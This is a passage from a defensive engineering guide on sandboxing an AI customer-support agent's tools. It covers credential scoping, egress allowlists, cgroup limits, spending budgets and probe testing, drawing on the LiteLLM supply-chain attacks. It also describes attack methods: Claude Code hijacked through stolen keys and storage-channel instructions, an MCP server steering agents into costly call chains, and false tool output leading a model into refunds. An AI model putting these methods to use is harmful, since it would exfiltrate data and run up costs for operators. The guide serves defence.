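The version that spread most widely worked from an ordinary child process and did not need access to the agent's memory, so running each tool in its own child process would have done little to protect the credentials. Separate containers would have limited only some of the effects.

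| Effect | What made it possible | Result with each tool in its own container |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs when Python starts | The installed package | It still runs, but only in containers that include the package |
| Theft of environment variables and `.env` files | Shared environment and user account | The malware gets only that container's credentials |
| Theft of cloud credentials | A route to the metadata service | No change unless the operator blocks the route |
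| Attempted spread through Kubernetes | A token with broad permissions | No change unless the operator removes or restricts the token |
| Runaway process creation | A bug in the malware | No change unless the operator limits the number of processes |

For the support agent, the shared process would mainly have increased the number of credentials lost at once. Suppose the company uses LiteLLM in the agent's loop and in `search_help`, the two places that call the model provider. In the shared process, the malware could take nine credentials from the environment or the `.env` file, plus the cloud role from the metadata service. With separate containers that hold only the keys they need and can't reach the metadata service, it would get only the model key and the search key.

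Much of the damage had no connection with agents. The malware ran equally well on developers' laptops and build servers. A company that isolates its production tools but leaves its publishing tokens on a build server would still be exposed to the kind of theft that started this attack.

### A separate identity for each tool

The first control is to give each tool, or each group of tools with the same needs, its own identity on the systems it calls, with a separate database login, cloud role and Kubernetes service account. If a tool is compromised, the attacker's code can then call other systems only with that tool's permissions, not all of the agent's.

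None of the support agent's 12 tools calls the Kubernetes API server, so the company can configure Kubernetes not to place a token in their pods. That would have stopped the third stage of the March malware in those pods. Four tools use the orders database, and each can have its own login. For example, the login for `track_parcel` needs only read access to delivery details. If the company revokes that login after an incident, refunds and order lookups keep working. With separate logins, the company can also see in the database log which tool sent each query.

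A separate identity gives little protection if it has too many permissions. LiteLLM was compromised a second time in October 2026, and The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarizes the project's root-cause analysis. LiteLLM ran an experimental agent platform that proposed code changes on GitHub. The platform used a token that belonged to the organization's owner and gave access to every repository, instead of a restricted service account.

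In May, someone committed the agent platform's master key to a public repository. The team flagged the key, but nobody revoked it. On October 10, the attacker used it to enter the platform and extract the owner's token. They then used LiteLLM's build workflows to steal tokens from two engineers. On October 21, they started a malicious release, version 1.107.0, with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. A token that could only propose changes to a single repository would probably have stopped the attack at the agent platform.

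Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) instead reports that the tokens came from the deployment's logs, which was LiteLLM's own explanation on the day. LiteLLM (2026) has since said that some of its early updates were inaccurate or incomplete and that the root-cause analysis replaces them.

An attacker can also copy a token and use it elsewhere. Okta's *LiteLLM supply chain attack* recommends short-lived tokens tied to the client that received them. With one such method, DPoP, the client must prove with each request that it holds the private key tied to the token. A token copied from a log is useless without that key. DPoP offers less protection while the attacker's code is still running in the tool, because the code can probably use the key too. Okta sells identity products, but DPoP is an open standard.

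### Default-deny egress

Egress is the network traffic that leaves a process, container or machine. A default-deny egress rule blocks all of it except connections to destinations the operator has named. This removes many of the network paths a compromised tool could use to reach other systems, and makes it harder for an attacker to send stolen data out.

The rule has to operate outside the tool's container, in a firewall or a proxy that all traffic must pass through. An environment variable that points programs to a proxy isn't enough, since hostile code can ignore it. Kubernetes has network policies for this, but they work only if the cluster's network plugin supports them. Otherwise, Kubernetes accepts the policy but nothing enforces it. Standard policies identify outside destinations by IP address, while providers usually publish domain names whose addresses change, so a proxy that checks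 names is often easier to maintain.

In March, a rule like this would have blocked the upload to `models.litellm.cloud`. A list of known malicious addresses would probably have missed it, because the attackers had registered the domain only the day before. A looser rule that allowed any domain containing "litellm" would have let the upload through. A rule that covered only internet traffic would not have stopped the malware from contacting the Kubernetes API server, which is usually on the internal network.

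Logs of refused connections are also useful evidence, because they record some of the attempted outbound connections. Datadog Security Labs advises anyone who installed the March releases to investigate outbound traffic and Kubernetes activity as well as check whether the package is present.

Egress rules most often fail because they allow too much. All the tools in a shared process share one allowlist, so the PDF parser can contact the email provider just because `send_email` needs to. Hostile code can also send out small amounts of data through name lookups if the container can ask a resolver for any domain. The code encodes the data in the names it looks up, and the resolver passes them to a server that the attacker controls. The resolver should therefore resolve only permitted names.

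### Blocking or hardening the metadata service

Blocking access to the metadata service removes one source of credentials an attacker can use to reach other systems. For the support agent, the company should block the service's address from every container except the one that runs `save_attachment`. That tool's role should permit only writing to the attachment store, because anyone who compromises the tool can still get the role's credentials. Some cloud platforms can instead give a role to a single pod, so that no tool needs the machine's own role.

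A service that must stay reachable can be hardened, though this protects less than blocking access to it. The newer version of Amazon's instance metadata service requires a program to get a session token with one type of request, then send that token in a header with a second type. This stops most server-side request forgery, because someone who controls only the address usually can't change the request type or add a header. It doesn't stop hostile code inside the tool, which can send both requests itself.

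Amazon also lets operators limit how many network hops the service's reply can travel. A limit of one normally prevents the reply from reaching a container with its own network interface. It has no effect on a container that shares the host machine's network, and an operator may have raised the limit to make another program work. Egress rules don't always block the metadata address, because traffic to it may never pass through the firewall at the network's edge. The company should test whether each container can reach the address rather than rely on the configuration.

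### Segmented internal networks

Segmentation divides the internal network into parts and permits only named connections between them. This stops a compromised tool from searching the network for services that trust its address. `read_attachment` would be unable to reach any internal service, and `track_parcel` would be able to reach only the orders database. By default, Kubernetes lets every pod connect to every other pod, so a company that has never set a network policy should assume its cluster is a single segment.

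The weak points are the systems that several segments share. If the support tools and the warehouse agent use the same message queue, a hostile message can pass through it without breaking any network rule. An attacker who takes over the orders database can use all of its connections. Temporary exceptions to these rules also tend to accumulate, because removing one might break something and leaving it causes no visible problem.

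Segmentation is still worthwhile for the support agent because the company can't easily add a login to every internal service that lacks one. Blocking the route to an old dashboard is usually quicker than adding authentication to the dashboard.

### Authorization at the receiving service

The receiving service can check each request itself instead of trusting every caller from the agent's address. It should establish which tool is calling, for which customer, and whether that tool may perform the operation. This check applies at the last step of the attack, where the service would otherwise accept the agent's identity and carry out any request. It still helps if the attacker uses a permitted connection and a valid identity.

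A token limited to the current customer's orders would restrict what a compromised tool could reach in the orders database. The refund job could check the warehouse's records to confirm a return before paying. The warehouse agent could accept a ticket's order number and reason code as data but require a person to approve any request in the ticket's free text.

The check is code and can have bugs. LiteLLM's gateway, which stores an organization's model keys and controls what each user can do, is an example. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports that a missing check let users with read-only access reach administrative functions and take over the gateway. A separate flaw let any user redirect the gateway's requests to another server and capture the keys. LiteLLM fixed both in version 1.83.9. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* describes a third flaw,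 a SQL injection vulnerability in the code that verifies users' API keys, which let an attacker's input change a database query.

A caller with enough privileges may also be able to turn the check off. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that in October, the attacker used the owner's token to disable the protection on a branch of the code. LiteLLM had also relaxed its release rule that week. Previously, only an account tied to one office laptop could approve a release, but the new rule let any two engineers start and approve one. The attacker had both engineers' tokens, so requiring two people gave no protection. An approval is more useful if it depends on something an attacker can't copy from another system, such as a hardware key a person has to touch.

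### Is an egress allowlist enough?

An egress allowlist would have blocked the upload in the March attack, but it is not enough on its own because it checks only a connection's destination, and a compromised tool could misuse an allowed address. Of these controls, it is the most tempting to rely on alone because it needs no changes to the tools or the services they call.

In November 2026, the security company Darktrace demonstrated this in a lab on a simulated corporate network. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes the test. Starting with a compromised machine and the Claude credentials stored on it, the researchers controlled Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, through text files kept in a storage feature of Anthropic's platform. The agent read its instructions and wrote its results there. It also copied a 1 GB file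 out of the network through the platform's file-upload service.

Once the agent was set up, all of its instructions and results passed through the same address that Claude Code uses to call the model, so an allowlist that let Claude Code work would also have allowed the attack.

The test assumed that the attacker had already stolen credentials. This is realistic, since the October version of the LiteLLM malware searched for the login files of Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cursor. Darktrace didn't exploit a vulnerability in Anthropic's platform and hasn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. It tested only that platform, although its chief AI officer, Tim Bazalgette, says OpenAI has an equivalent file-upload service.

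A standard API key could reach the storage feature, but credentials issued through OAuth could not. A credential with narrower permissions would therefore have closed the channel that carried the instructions, even though the allowlist permitted the address. A credential broker that only makes model calls would have a similar effect, provided the tool has no other way to reach the provider.

An attacker on the support agent could use a simpler method. In the shared process, the allowlist has to include the email provider, so a compromised PDF parser could email customer records to the attacker. It could also copy them to the attacker's own account at the cloud storage service, if the service uses the same address for the attacker's account and the agent's. An allowlist alone is therefore not enough for a shared process. It works much better when each tool runs in its own process, because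 the parser's allowlist can then be empty.

Bazalgette recommends monitoring an agent's traffic and the programs it starts for departures from its normal behaviour, such as a sudden increase in the data it sends to the model provider. This may catch malicious activity that an allowlist permits, but it detects attacks in progress rather than preventing them. Darktrace sells this kind of detection, so it has an interest in recommending it.

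### What `track_parcel` can reach

`track_parcel` fetches delivery updates from the carrier's website, which makes it the support agent's only web-fetch tool. The number of systems it can reach depends on the company's network, so the count below rests on these invented assumptions:

- The 10 credentials open 10 systems. Six are outside the company's network: the payment, carrier, email, model, translation and cloud storage services. Four are inside: the orders database, customer records, search and ticketing.
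- Eight more systems are within reach inside the network: the metadata service, the Kubernetes API server, a message queue and five services without a login. The queue accepts messages from any internal caller.
- The agent's pod has a Kubernetes token with some useful permissions. The cloud role opens only the storage service.
- The egress rule operates at the edge of the network and doesn't affect internal traffic.
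- The company doesn't use a credential broker.

A system counts as usable if the tool can connect to it and get it to do something, such as return credentials. Each row adds one control to those above it.

| Controls in place | Systems it can connect to | Systems it can use |
|---|---|---|
| None (shared process) | 18, plus the rest of the internet | 18 |
| Its own container and identity | 18, plus the rest of the internet | 10 |
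| Default-deny egress | 13 | 9 |
| Blocked metadata service | 12 | 8 |
| Segmented internal network | 2 | 2 |
| Authorization at the receiving service | 2 | 2, with access to one customer's orders |

With its own identity, the tool can still use the carrier, the orders database, the queue, the five services without a login and the metadata service. The metadata service gives it the cloud role, which lets it use a tenth system, the storage service. The egress rule blocks storage and the rest of the internet but not the internal services, so it removes only one usable system. Its greater benefit is that it also closes most of the routes for sending stolen data out.

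The order of the rows affects how much credit each control gets. If the company enforced the egress rule at the tool's container and the rule covered internal and metadata traffic, the count would fall to two immediately. Segmentation and the metadata block would then be backups in case somebody misconfigured the rule.

If the company added a tool that opened links from customers, it couldn't list the destinations in advance, so the tool should have no credentials and no route to internal addresses. A public domain name can point to an internal address, and a harmless page can redirect to one. The proxy therefore has to check the IP address behind each name and repeat the check after every redirect.

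The table counts only the connections that `track_parcel` makes itself. The tool's output still goes into the prompt, where a false delivery report could lead the model to issue a refund or open a ticket that the warehouse agent will read. Even if the harness accepts only a date and a status from a fixed list, a compromised tool could report a delivered parcel as lost. The refund tool should therefore check the delivery status directly with the carrier before it pays.

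## Preventing one tool from exhausting shared resources

Network controls don't stop a tool from using up the memory, processor time or paid quota that the rest of the agent needs. This risk was greatest in the support company's original shared process, where 12 tools ran in 4 GiB. The company's placement plan removes part of the risk, because a PDF parser in its own sandbox can have its own memory limit. But the tools in long-lived containers still serve all 40 sessions, and any tool's output can trigger more model calls, each of which is billed.

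### How one tool starves the others

Python servers often handle many sessions on one thread with an event loop, a scheduler that runs one task until it has to wait and then switches to another. This works only if every task gives up the thread while it waits. A blocking call, such as a web request through a library not written for the event loop, holds the thread until the reply arrives.

Suppose `track_parcel` makes a blocking call and the carrier takes 8 seconds to respond. None of the 40 sessions can make progress in that time. The customer who asked about the parcel would have waited anyway, but the other 39 sessions lose up to 39 × 8 = 312 session-seconds in total, or less if some were already waiting for a slow model reply. The process also can't respond to health checks while it is blocked, so a longer stall may lead Kubernetes to restart it, which ends every session.

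Moving the call to a worker thread fixes this, since the event loop keeps running while the worker waits. It helps much less with heavy computation. In the standard build of Python, all threads share an interpreter lock, and only the thread that holds it can run Python code. A thread that computes without a pause has to release the lock about every 5 milliseconds if others are waiting, so the other sessions slow down but don't stop. But some compiled code, including Python's regular-expression module, keeps the lock until it finishes. A pattern search that takes a minute on a hostile string therefore freezes all 40 sessions for that long, even from a worker thread. Free-threaded builds of Python remove the lock, but the tools still compete for the same cores.

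Running out of memory causes a more abrupt failure. Suppose the process uses 800 MiB when idle, each document parse adds 600 MiB, and the limit is 4,096 MiB. Five simultaneous parses fit, at 3,800 MiB, but a sixth would bring the total to 4,400 MiB, and the kernel may then kill the process, ending every session. Testing can easily miss this because six parses rarely overlap. If each of the 40 sessions spends 5% of its time parsing, independently of the others, an average of two parses run at once, but six or more overlap about 1.4% of the time, or roughly 50 seconds in every hour.

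Leaks take longer to cause trouble and are harder to trace. Linux limits how many files and connections a process can have open, often to 1,024 by default. If `save_attachment` forgets to close one file per call, the process reaches the limit after fewer than 1,024 calls. After that, no tool can open a file or connection, and the error appears in whichever tool tries next. *OpenClaw Gateway File Descriptor Exhaustion Fix*, a repair script by the user thomas-jian-zhang, reports that OpenClaw's Gateway can hang this way when it watches too many files for changes. Database connections can run out sooner. If the pool holds ten and `lookup_order` doesn't return its connection after an error, ten errors leave every session waiting for a connection.

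A tool that starts other programs can leave them running. A browser left running after the tool call ends keeps using memory, and a program that keeps starting copies of itself can crash the whole machine, as the LiteLLM malware did because of a bug.

### Retries that spend money

When a tool returns an error, the model often tries again, and the basic agent loop doesn't limit the number of retries. If a session makes a $0.04 model call every 5 seconds, its 720 calls an hour cost $28.80. If all 40 sessions do this, the company spends $1,152 an hour. This is more likely than it sounds, because a single fault, such as an expired carrier key, gives every session that tracks a parcel the same error.

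A constant $0.04 per call is also likely too low, because the harness resends the growing conversation with each call. If each call costs a tenth of a cent more than the last, one session spends about $288 in the first hour instead of $28.80. Cached prompts would reduce the increase, and the conversation would eventually fill the model's context window.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat costly actions without an effective limit. The scanner flagged 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. That is under 1% of the projects, but the true share could be higher because the review didn't measure how many loops the scanner missed.

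Most popular frameworks offer a turn limit. Hou and colleagues found that developers leave it out, set it badly or put it outside the code path that repeats. In one project, the code that calls the model contained its own loop, which ran for as long as the model kept issuing web search calls. A turn limit in the surrounding framework would presumably have counted the whole loop as one call.

Some of these loops have cost money. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public bug reports in 21 agent projects. The largest was about $2,150, far less than the $600,000 of credits stolen from METR. Khan chose projects partly because they had reported such problems, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur across frameworks but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

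### Two ways that tools crashed OpenClaw

OpenClaw's developers warn that a plugin bug can crash the Gateway, and Trilogy AI's *[Postmortem] When Your AI Tools (OpenClaw) Keep Crashing* describes crashes that occurred on version 2026.4.5. In one type, a command the agent had started in the background printed output after the agent's run ended. OpenClaw's core neither stored nor ignored the late output, and the Gateway crashed. Trilogy AI found four matching reports on GitHub.

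The command ran in a separate process that shared no memory with the Gateway. That wasn't enough to prevent the crash, because the fault was in the code that received the command's output. That code must handle output that arrives late, never ends or is far too large, and the support company should test its own harness with all three.

Trilogy AI also reports that browser automation filled the Gateway's default 4 GB JavaScript heap. The evidence for this cause is weaker, since it is mainly a crash after more than two hours of heavy browser use. The cause is still plausible, and OpenClaw's troubleshooting guide has an entry for Gateways that exit because of memory. Such a heap limit doesn't protect the other tools, because the whole process ends when the heap is full.

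### Accidents and deliberate attacks

All of these failures can happen by accident, and an attacker can cause most of them with little effort. Six customer accounts each uploading a heavy PDF at the same moment could end all 40 sessions. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, lists wasting memory, exhausting quotas and running up bills among attackers' goals, and calls the last "Denial of Cash".

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a malicious MCP server to test how far an attacker could raise an agent's costs. They changed only the text the model reads, such as the tools' descriptions and return messages. The tools kept their function signatures and still delivered the correct final result, but the text steered the agent into a long chain of wordy tool calls. Across six models, the attack raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. A user who checks only the answer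 would notice nothing except the delay. Capping the length of each model reply wouldn't prevent the attack, because the cost builds up over many replies.

Limiting the number of customer requests is therefore a poor defence. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly says that denial of service in agents often comes from making each request use a lot of resources, not from sending many requests. The company has to limit the resources a request can use after the agent accepts it.

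The same limits work against accidents and attacks, but an attacker can adapt to them. Someone who learns that each session may parse one file at a time can open more sessions. Hostile code inside the process can also reset a counter or switch off a check, so limits against attackers must run outside the process, as the credential broker does. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentKernel* that even the best current products for governing agents still run inside the agent's process.

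### Why a timeout inside the process is weak

A timeout often fails to stop a slow tool that runs in the agent's own process. Python's `asyncio` library cancels a task by raising an exception at the next point where the task yields control to the event loop, and a blocking call contains no such point. If the company puts a 3-second timeout on the 8-second carrier call, the timer can't fire on time because it needs the thread that the call is blocking. At best, the timeout takes effect once the call has returned.

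If the call runs in a worker thread, the timeout fires on time and the customer gets an error message, but the thread keeps running because Python has no supported way to kill it. An abandoned parse still holds its 600 MiB, and the customer can now start another. The thread also keeps its place in the pool. By default, `asyncio` uses at most four more threads than the machine has cores, so on a four-core machine, eight stuck calls block every tool that relies on the pool.

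A timer based on operating-system signals can interrupt Python code on the main thread by raising an exception. But Python runs the signal's handler only between its own instructions, so a long computation in a compiled PDF library may finish before the handler runs. The tool's code can also catch the exception and continue, either deliberately or because a developer wrote an error handler that catches everything.

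The operating system can kill a separate process at any moment, even in the middle of native code, and reclaim its memory, files and connections. The developer still has to ensure that the kill happens. In Python's process pool, a timeout ends the agent's wait for the result but leaves the worker running. `subprocess.run` kills the child process when its timeout expires, but not the programs that the child has started. OpenClaw's release notes include a fix for this kind of problem that stops an updater's whole process tree after a timeout.

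Killing a process doesn't undo requests it has already sent to other systems. If `issue_refund` times out, the payment provider may have paid the customer before the process was killed, and a retry could pay them twice. Many payment providers accept a unique key with each request and ignore repeat requests with the same key. The harness should create this key once per refund and reuse it if the model retries.

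### Memory, process and file limits

Linux can limit the resources of a group of processes with control groups, or cgroups, which container systems use to set memory and processor limits. The table lists the most useful cgroup settings and the separate limit on open files.

| Limit | What it catches | What happens if it is too low |
|---|---|---|
| `memory.max` | Memory growth; the kernel kills at the limit | Large but legitimate documents fail |
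| `memory.high` | Memory growth; the kernel slows the group and reclaims memory | The tool crawls until a timeout kills it |
| `cpu.max` | Heavy computation | Healthy calls run slowly and exceed their timeouts |
| `pids.max` | Runaway child processes and threads | Libraries that start one thread per core fail with confusing errors |
| `io.max` | Heavy disk reading and writing | Saving a normal attachment takes too long |
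| Open files per process | Leaked files and connections | Every tool in the process fails at busy times |

These limits protect the agent only if the tool has its own group. If the company moved each parse to a child process but kept one 4 GiB limit for the whole container, six parses would still exceed it. The kernel usually kills the process using the most memory, which would be the agent at 800 MiB rather than a parser at 600 MiB, so the move would have made no difference to the customers.

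*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other settings that help when something goes wrong. With `memory.oom.group`, the kernel kills every process in the group together, which avoids leaving part of a tool running. Recent versions of Kubernetes apply it to containers by default, so the kernel would kill the agent and all six parsers in the example above. `cgroup.kill` ends every process in a group, including any that start during the kill. It is the most reliable way to enforce a timeout on a tool that starts other programs.

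With a separate group for each parse, the parse limits and the agent's memory must together fit within the original 4 GiB. If the company allows 768 MiB per parse and four parses at once, the total with the agent's 800 MiB is 3,872 MiB, which leaves 224 MiB for the sandboxes' overhead. If a PDF then expands to several gigabytes, only its own sandbox is killed, and one customer sees an error.

### How much agents' tools use

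A memory limit is hard to choose because agents' needs change quickly. Zheng and colleagues measured this by running Claude Code on programming tasks from the SWE-rebench benchmark, in containers with no resource limits, and recording memory and processor use once a second. Of the 144 runs, 111 used the model GLM-4.7-Flash and 33 used Claude Haiku 4.5 on a subset of the same tasks.

The agent program used a steady 185 MB or so of memory. Tool calls such as running tests or installing packages raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for only a second or two. The most extreme task averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times its average. Tool calls accounted for 98.5% of the bursts above 300 MB in the Haiku runs, but only 67.3% in the GLM runs. Since the bursts were barely longer than the interval between samples, the true peaks may have been higher.

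The agents used little processor time, averaging 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, so memory would run out first on a machine shared by many agents. By the paper's estimate, 128 GB of memory has room for only 32 to 64 agents if each one reserves its peak usage.

Given these figures, no single memory limit on the whole container works well. Zheng and colleagues calculate that a limit at the peak leaves over 90% of the memory idle, while a limit near the average kills the agent during a burst and destroys its unsaved conversation. Bursts are hard to predict from the tool's name. The same shell tool typically added 13.5 MB for a Git command, while the larger test runs added 518 MB. Memory use also did not rise noticeably with longer conversations.

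Retries added to the growth. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and in the worst case 502 MB of memory built up without being released. Rerunning tests after each change is normal for a coding agent, so these percentages don't measure waste. But because memory can build up across retries, a limit that suits the first attempt may be too low for the fifth.

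Zheng and colleagues then built a controller that puts each shell command in its own cgroup and slows or freezes low-priority work when memory runs short. They tested it on three recorded memory traces, replayed at 50 times their original speed, with 1,100 MB available for a combined demand of about 1,233 MB. Without the controller, the kernel killed one of the three processes, but with it all three finished and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. This was a small test on replayed traces, and the controller needs kernel patches that Linux had not accepted when they published. The company can still use ordinary cgroups to set a separate limit for each tool or call.

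A later paper, *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), covers more kinds of agent. It uses seven benchmarks to measure agents that answer questions from a local document index, search the web or write code. The table shows how the three kinds differed when handling one request at a time.

| Kind of agent | Share of time in local tools | Average processor use, in cores | Peak memory |
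|---|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | 62% | 0.86 | Up to 99 GB |
| Web search | 10.5% | 0.14 | About 13 GB |
| Coding | 39% | 0.22 | 9–156 MB |

The coding agents' peaks are far below the gigabytes that Zheng and colleagues saw, probably partly because Choi and colleagues measured only the tools' containers, not the agent program, and averaged the peaks over each benchmark. The two studies also used different tasks. Developers should measure their own tools on the largest inputs those tools are meant to accept, rather than use either study's numbers as defaults.

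Choi and colleagues also increased the load from 0.5 to 6 requests a second. One retrieval benchmark became 13.1 times slower because its tools competed for the processor, while web search hardly slowed down. One coding benchmark became 6.4 times slower, mainly because it saturated the disk. A company monitoring only memory and processor use would have missed the disk problem.

Fixed limits also waste resources when agents spend most of their time waiting. *TenonAgent* (2026) notes that systems such as Kubernetes keep the same allocation for a sandbox's whole life, even though an agent needs very little while it waits for the model. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes DeepSeek's platform for training agents, adds that a sandbox can hold memory long after its processor goes idle. The support agent can avoid most of this waste by starting a new parser for each file, as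 planned.

### Concurrency caps and queues

A concurrency cap limits how many calls run at once. It can keep a sixth parse from exhausting memory, but only if each parse stays within its expected size, so the cap and the memory limit depend on each other.

The same cap can help one tool and hurt another. Choi and colleagues limited the number of simultaneous tool calls to the number of processor cores. This made retrieval 3.23 times faster on average, because the calls had been slowing each other down, but it made coding 2.76 times slower, because calls that could have overlapped had to wait. The parser is closer to the retrieval case. `search_help` mostly waits for a remote service, so a cap equal to the number of cores would delay customers for no benefit.

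Calls above the cap have to wait or fail, and an unlimited queue hides the overload without relieving it. If a parse takes 6 seconds and four run at once, the company can handle 40 files a minute. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 files every minute, and after half an hour a new file waits seven and a half minutes. Many customers will have left by then, but the parser will still process their files. With a limit of eight waiting files, nobody waits more than 12 seconds for a parse to start, and the agent can immediately ask anyone else to try again later.

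One customer could fill all 12 places by uploading 12 files, so each session also needs its own cap, perhaps one parse at a time. Caps can also cause deadlocks. If a tool keeps its place while waiting for another tool that needs a place under the same cap, enough simultaneous calls will leave them all waiting for each other.

### Retry limits and circuit breakers

A retry limit has to account for every layer that retries. If the web client, the tool and the model each make three attempts, one question about a parcel can result in 27 requests to the carrier. It is simpler to retry in only one layer, with a growing and slightly random delay, and to tell the model whether trying again could help. Retrying won't fix an expired key, for example. Allowing no retries would be too strict, because a brief network fault would then send a customer to a human agent unnecessarily.

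The harness also needs to limit the total number of model and tool calls for each customer message, including calls by any sub-agents. Counting only identical calls isn't enough, because the model often changes the arguments slightly. A low limit can cut off a legitimate request about several orders, so the company should check how many calls successful conversations use before setting it.

A circuit breaker stops calls to a service after repeated failures, waits, and then lets one call through to test whether the service has recovered. It suits faults that affect many sessions at once. If all 40 sessions retry calls with an expired carrier key every 5 seconds, they make 8 calls a second, and a breaker set to trip after five failures stops them in under a second.

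The breaker protects the carrier, but it may not save the company money. Each call to `track_parcel` now fails immediately, and the model may keep calling it at $0.04 per attempt. The harness should therefore remove the tool from the model's list while the breaker is open.

A breaker that counts every error can also be used to attack the agent, because one customer who enters a few invalid parcel numbers can turn off tracking for everyone. The breaker should count only signs that the service itself has failed, such as timeouts, server errors and rejected keys.

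### Spending budgets

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a widely used list of the main risks in applications built on language models. Its entry *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up charges on a service that bills by use. OWASP recommends user quotas, timeouts, monitoring and limits on queued and total actions, among other measures. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists the risk sixth in the 2026 edition, up from tenth. The 2025 entry is mostly about excessive queries to the model, so it is more useful for setting quotas and budgets than for limiting a tool's memory or child processes.

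Of these controls, only a budget directly limits the loss, whatever causes it. Suppose the company allows $2 per session. A looping session reaches that limit after 50 calls, or a little over four minutes. But if a new looping session replaces each one that ends, 40 concurrent sessions still spend $1,152 an hour, so the company also needs an hourly limit across all sessions.

Budgets often fail because the program checks the balance before a call and subtracts the cost only afterwards. If $0.10 remains and all 40 sessions check at the same moment before making a $0.04 call, all of them pass the check and together spend $1.60. Khan tested this kind of race with an agent that delegates work to several others. The unprotected version exceeded its budget in all 30 runs. The version with a Python counter, which used a lock to make the check and the subtraction a single step, never exceeded its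 budget.

The program also has to reserve the money before it knows what the call will cost. Khan's default estimate set aside four to six times the actual cost, and a program that uses such an estimate will refuse calls that its budget could cover. For reasoning models, the estimate can instead be too low, because the provider also charges for hidden reasoning that the usual limit on output length doesn't cover. For these models, Khan recommends relying first on the provider's own limits on reasoning.

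The credential broker can keep the counter, since it already makes the model calls. If the provider offers a spending cap, it is a useful backup.

An attacker can shut the agent down for every customer by using up its hourly budget. This may still be better than an unlimited bill, and the company can reduce the disruption. OWASP recommends that systems lose functions gradually under heavy load. At 80% of the hourly budget, the support agent could refuse new attachments, switch to a cheaper model, and reserve the remaining money for logged-in customers with a recent order. At 100%, it could use a plain web form to take messages for human staff without calling a model.

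## Testing the deployment and responding to a compromise

A misspelled setting, an old kernel or an unsupported network plugin can leave any of the support agent's limits switched off without an error message. To check that the limits work, the company can replace each tool's code with a probe that attempts everything the tool should be unable to do, and run the probe where the real tool runs.

### Running a hostile tool

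The company first plants dummy credentials wherever it found real ones during its inventory, such as the environment, the `.env` file, the agent's memory and the files where other tools keep their secrets. Each dummy has a different value, so the company can tell which route a leaked value took. The harness then calls the probe as an ordinary tool.

| What the probe tries | Pass condition | Common false pass |
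|---|---|---|
| Read the dummy credentials | It finds none of the values | The test copy never held any credentials |
| Open another tool's files and overwrite its own code | Both attempts fail | The files don't exist in the test copy |
| Contact an unlisted host by name and by IP address | Nothing arrives, and the firewall or proxy logs a refusal | The probe obeyed a proxy setting that hostile code would ignore |
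| Get credentials from the metadata service | It gets none | The test ran on a laptop, which has no metadata service |
| Exceed its memory limit | The kernel kills only this tool, and other sessions keep working | The probe reserved memory without writing to it, and Linux doesn't count untouched memory |
| Start a background program that outlives the timeout | A check from the host finds no process left | The tester checked only that the agent reported a timeout |
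| Leave a file for the next call | The next call can't find it | The next call went to a different container |

A failed attempt can mean that the limit works or that the probe is broken, so the company should first run the same probe in the old shared process, where most of these attempts should succeed. The unlisted host should be a server the company controls, so that it can check the server's log to see whether anything arrived.

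Some tools need exceptions. For example, `save_attachment` has to reach the metadata service, so its test should check that the cloud role permits only writing to the attachment store. Each real tool also has to pass its ordinary tests under the same limits, because a limit that is too tight will break the tool.

Many false passes come from testing in the wrong place. A build server usually starts with a clean environment, so the probe has no credentials to find. An engineer who opens a shell in a running container may be running as a different user from the tool, and any limits that the launcher applies to each call won't apply to the shell. The probe should record its user ID, kernel version, control group and the names of its environment variables, so that the company can compare them with the real tool's.

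NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that coding agents often sandbox only tool calls, while the commands that start local MCP servers run outside the sandbox. If the company moved `translate_message` to such a server, it should run the probe when the server starts as well as during a tool call. NVIDIA also warns against software that remembers approvals. If refunds above the hourly total need a person's approval, the tester should get one approved, then repeat the request and check that it waits for a new approval.

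A misled model can do harm without crossing any of these boundaries, so the company also needs a script that directly sends the harness a request to refund another customer's order. Testing this through the model is less reliable because the model may refuse. In the *Ring-0 by Default* experiments, the model under Gemini CLI read a secret without being blocked but masked it in the output, so a tester who looked only at the output would have recorded a pass.

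NVIDIA recommends validating sandboxes regularly. For the support agent, a change to an image, a host or the cluster's network plugin is a good reason to repeat the tests.

### What static auditing adds

Probes test only what the tester thinks to try. A static audit examines source code without running it, so it can find faults on paths that no test call reaches.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ClawAudit, a set of rules for detecting faults typical of agents, such as fetching an address supplied by the model without checking it. ClawAudit has 47 rules for Semgrep, which matches patterns in code, and 30 for CodeQL, which queries a database built from the code.

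ClawAudit bases its rules on 229 OpenClaw security advisories published before April 2026. It then tests the finished rules once, on 217 later advisories that were not seen while the rules were being written. Adding these rules to each scanner's existing ones raised Semgrep's detection rate on the later advisories from 21.7% to 66.8%, and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%.

These figures are probably too high. A scanner got credit for an advisory if it raised any warning in any file that the fix had changed, even if the warning was about something else. The benchmark has no matching set of harmless files, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from raising more warnings.

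ClawAudit did much worse on live code. In OpenClaw's repository as of June 2026, Semgrep raised 3,473 warnings with the added rules and CodeQL raised 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 warnings from each tool and judged three of each 25 to be correct, a precision of 12%. With a sample of 25, the true precision could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. The reviewer counted a warning as correct if the code matched the rule's pattern, whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

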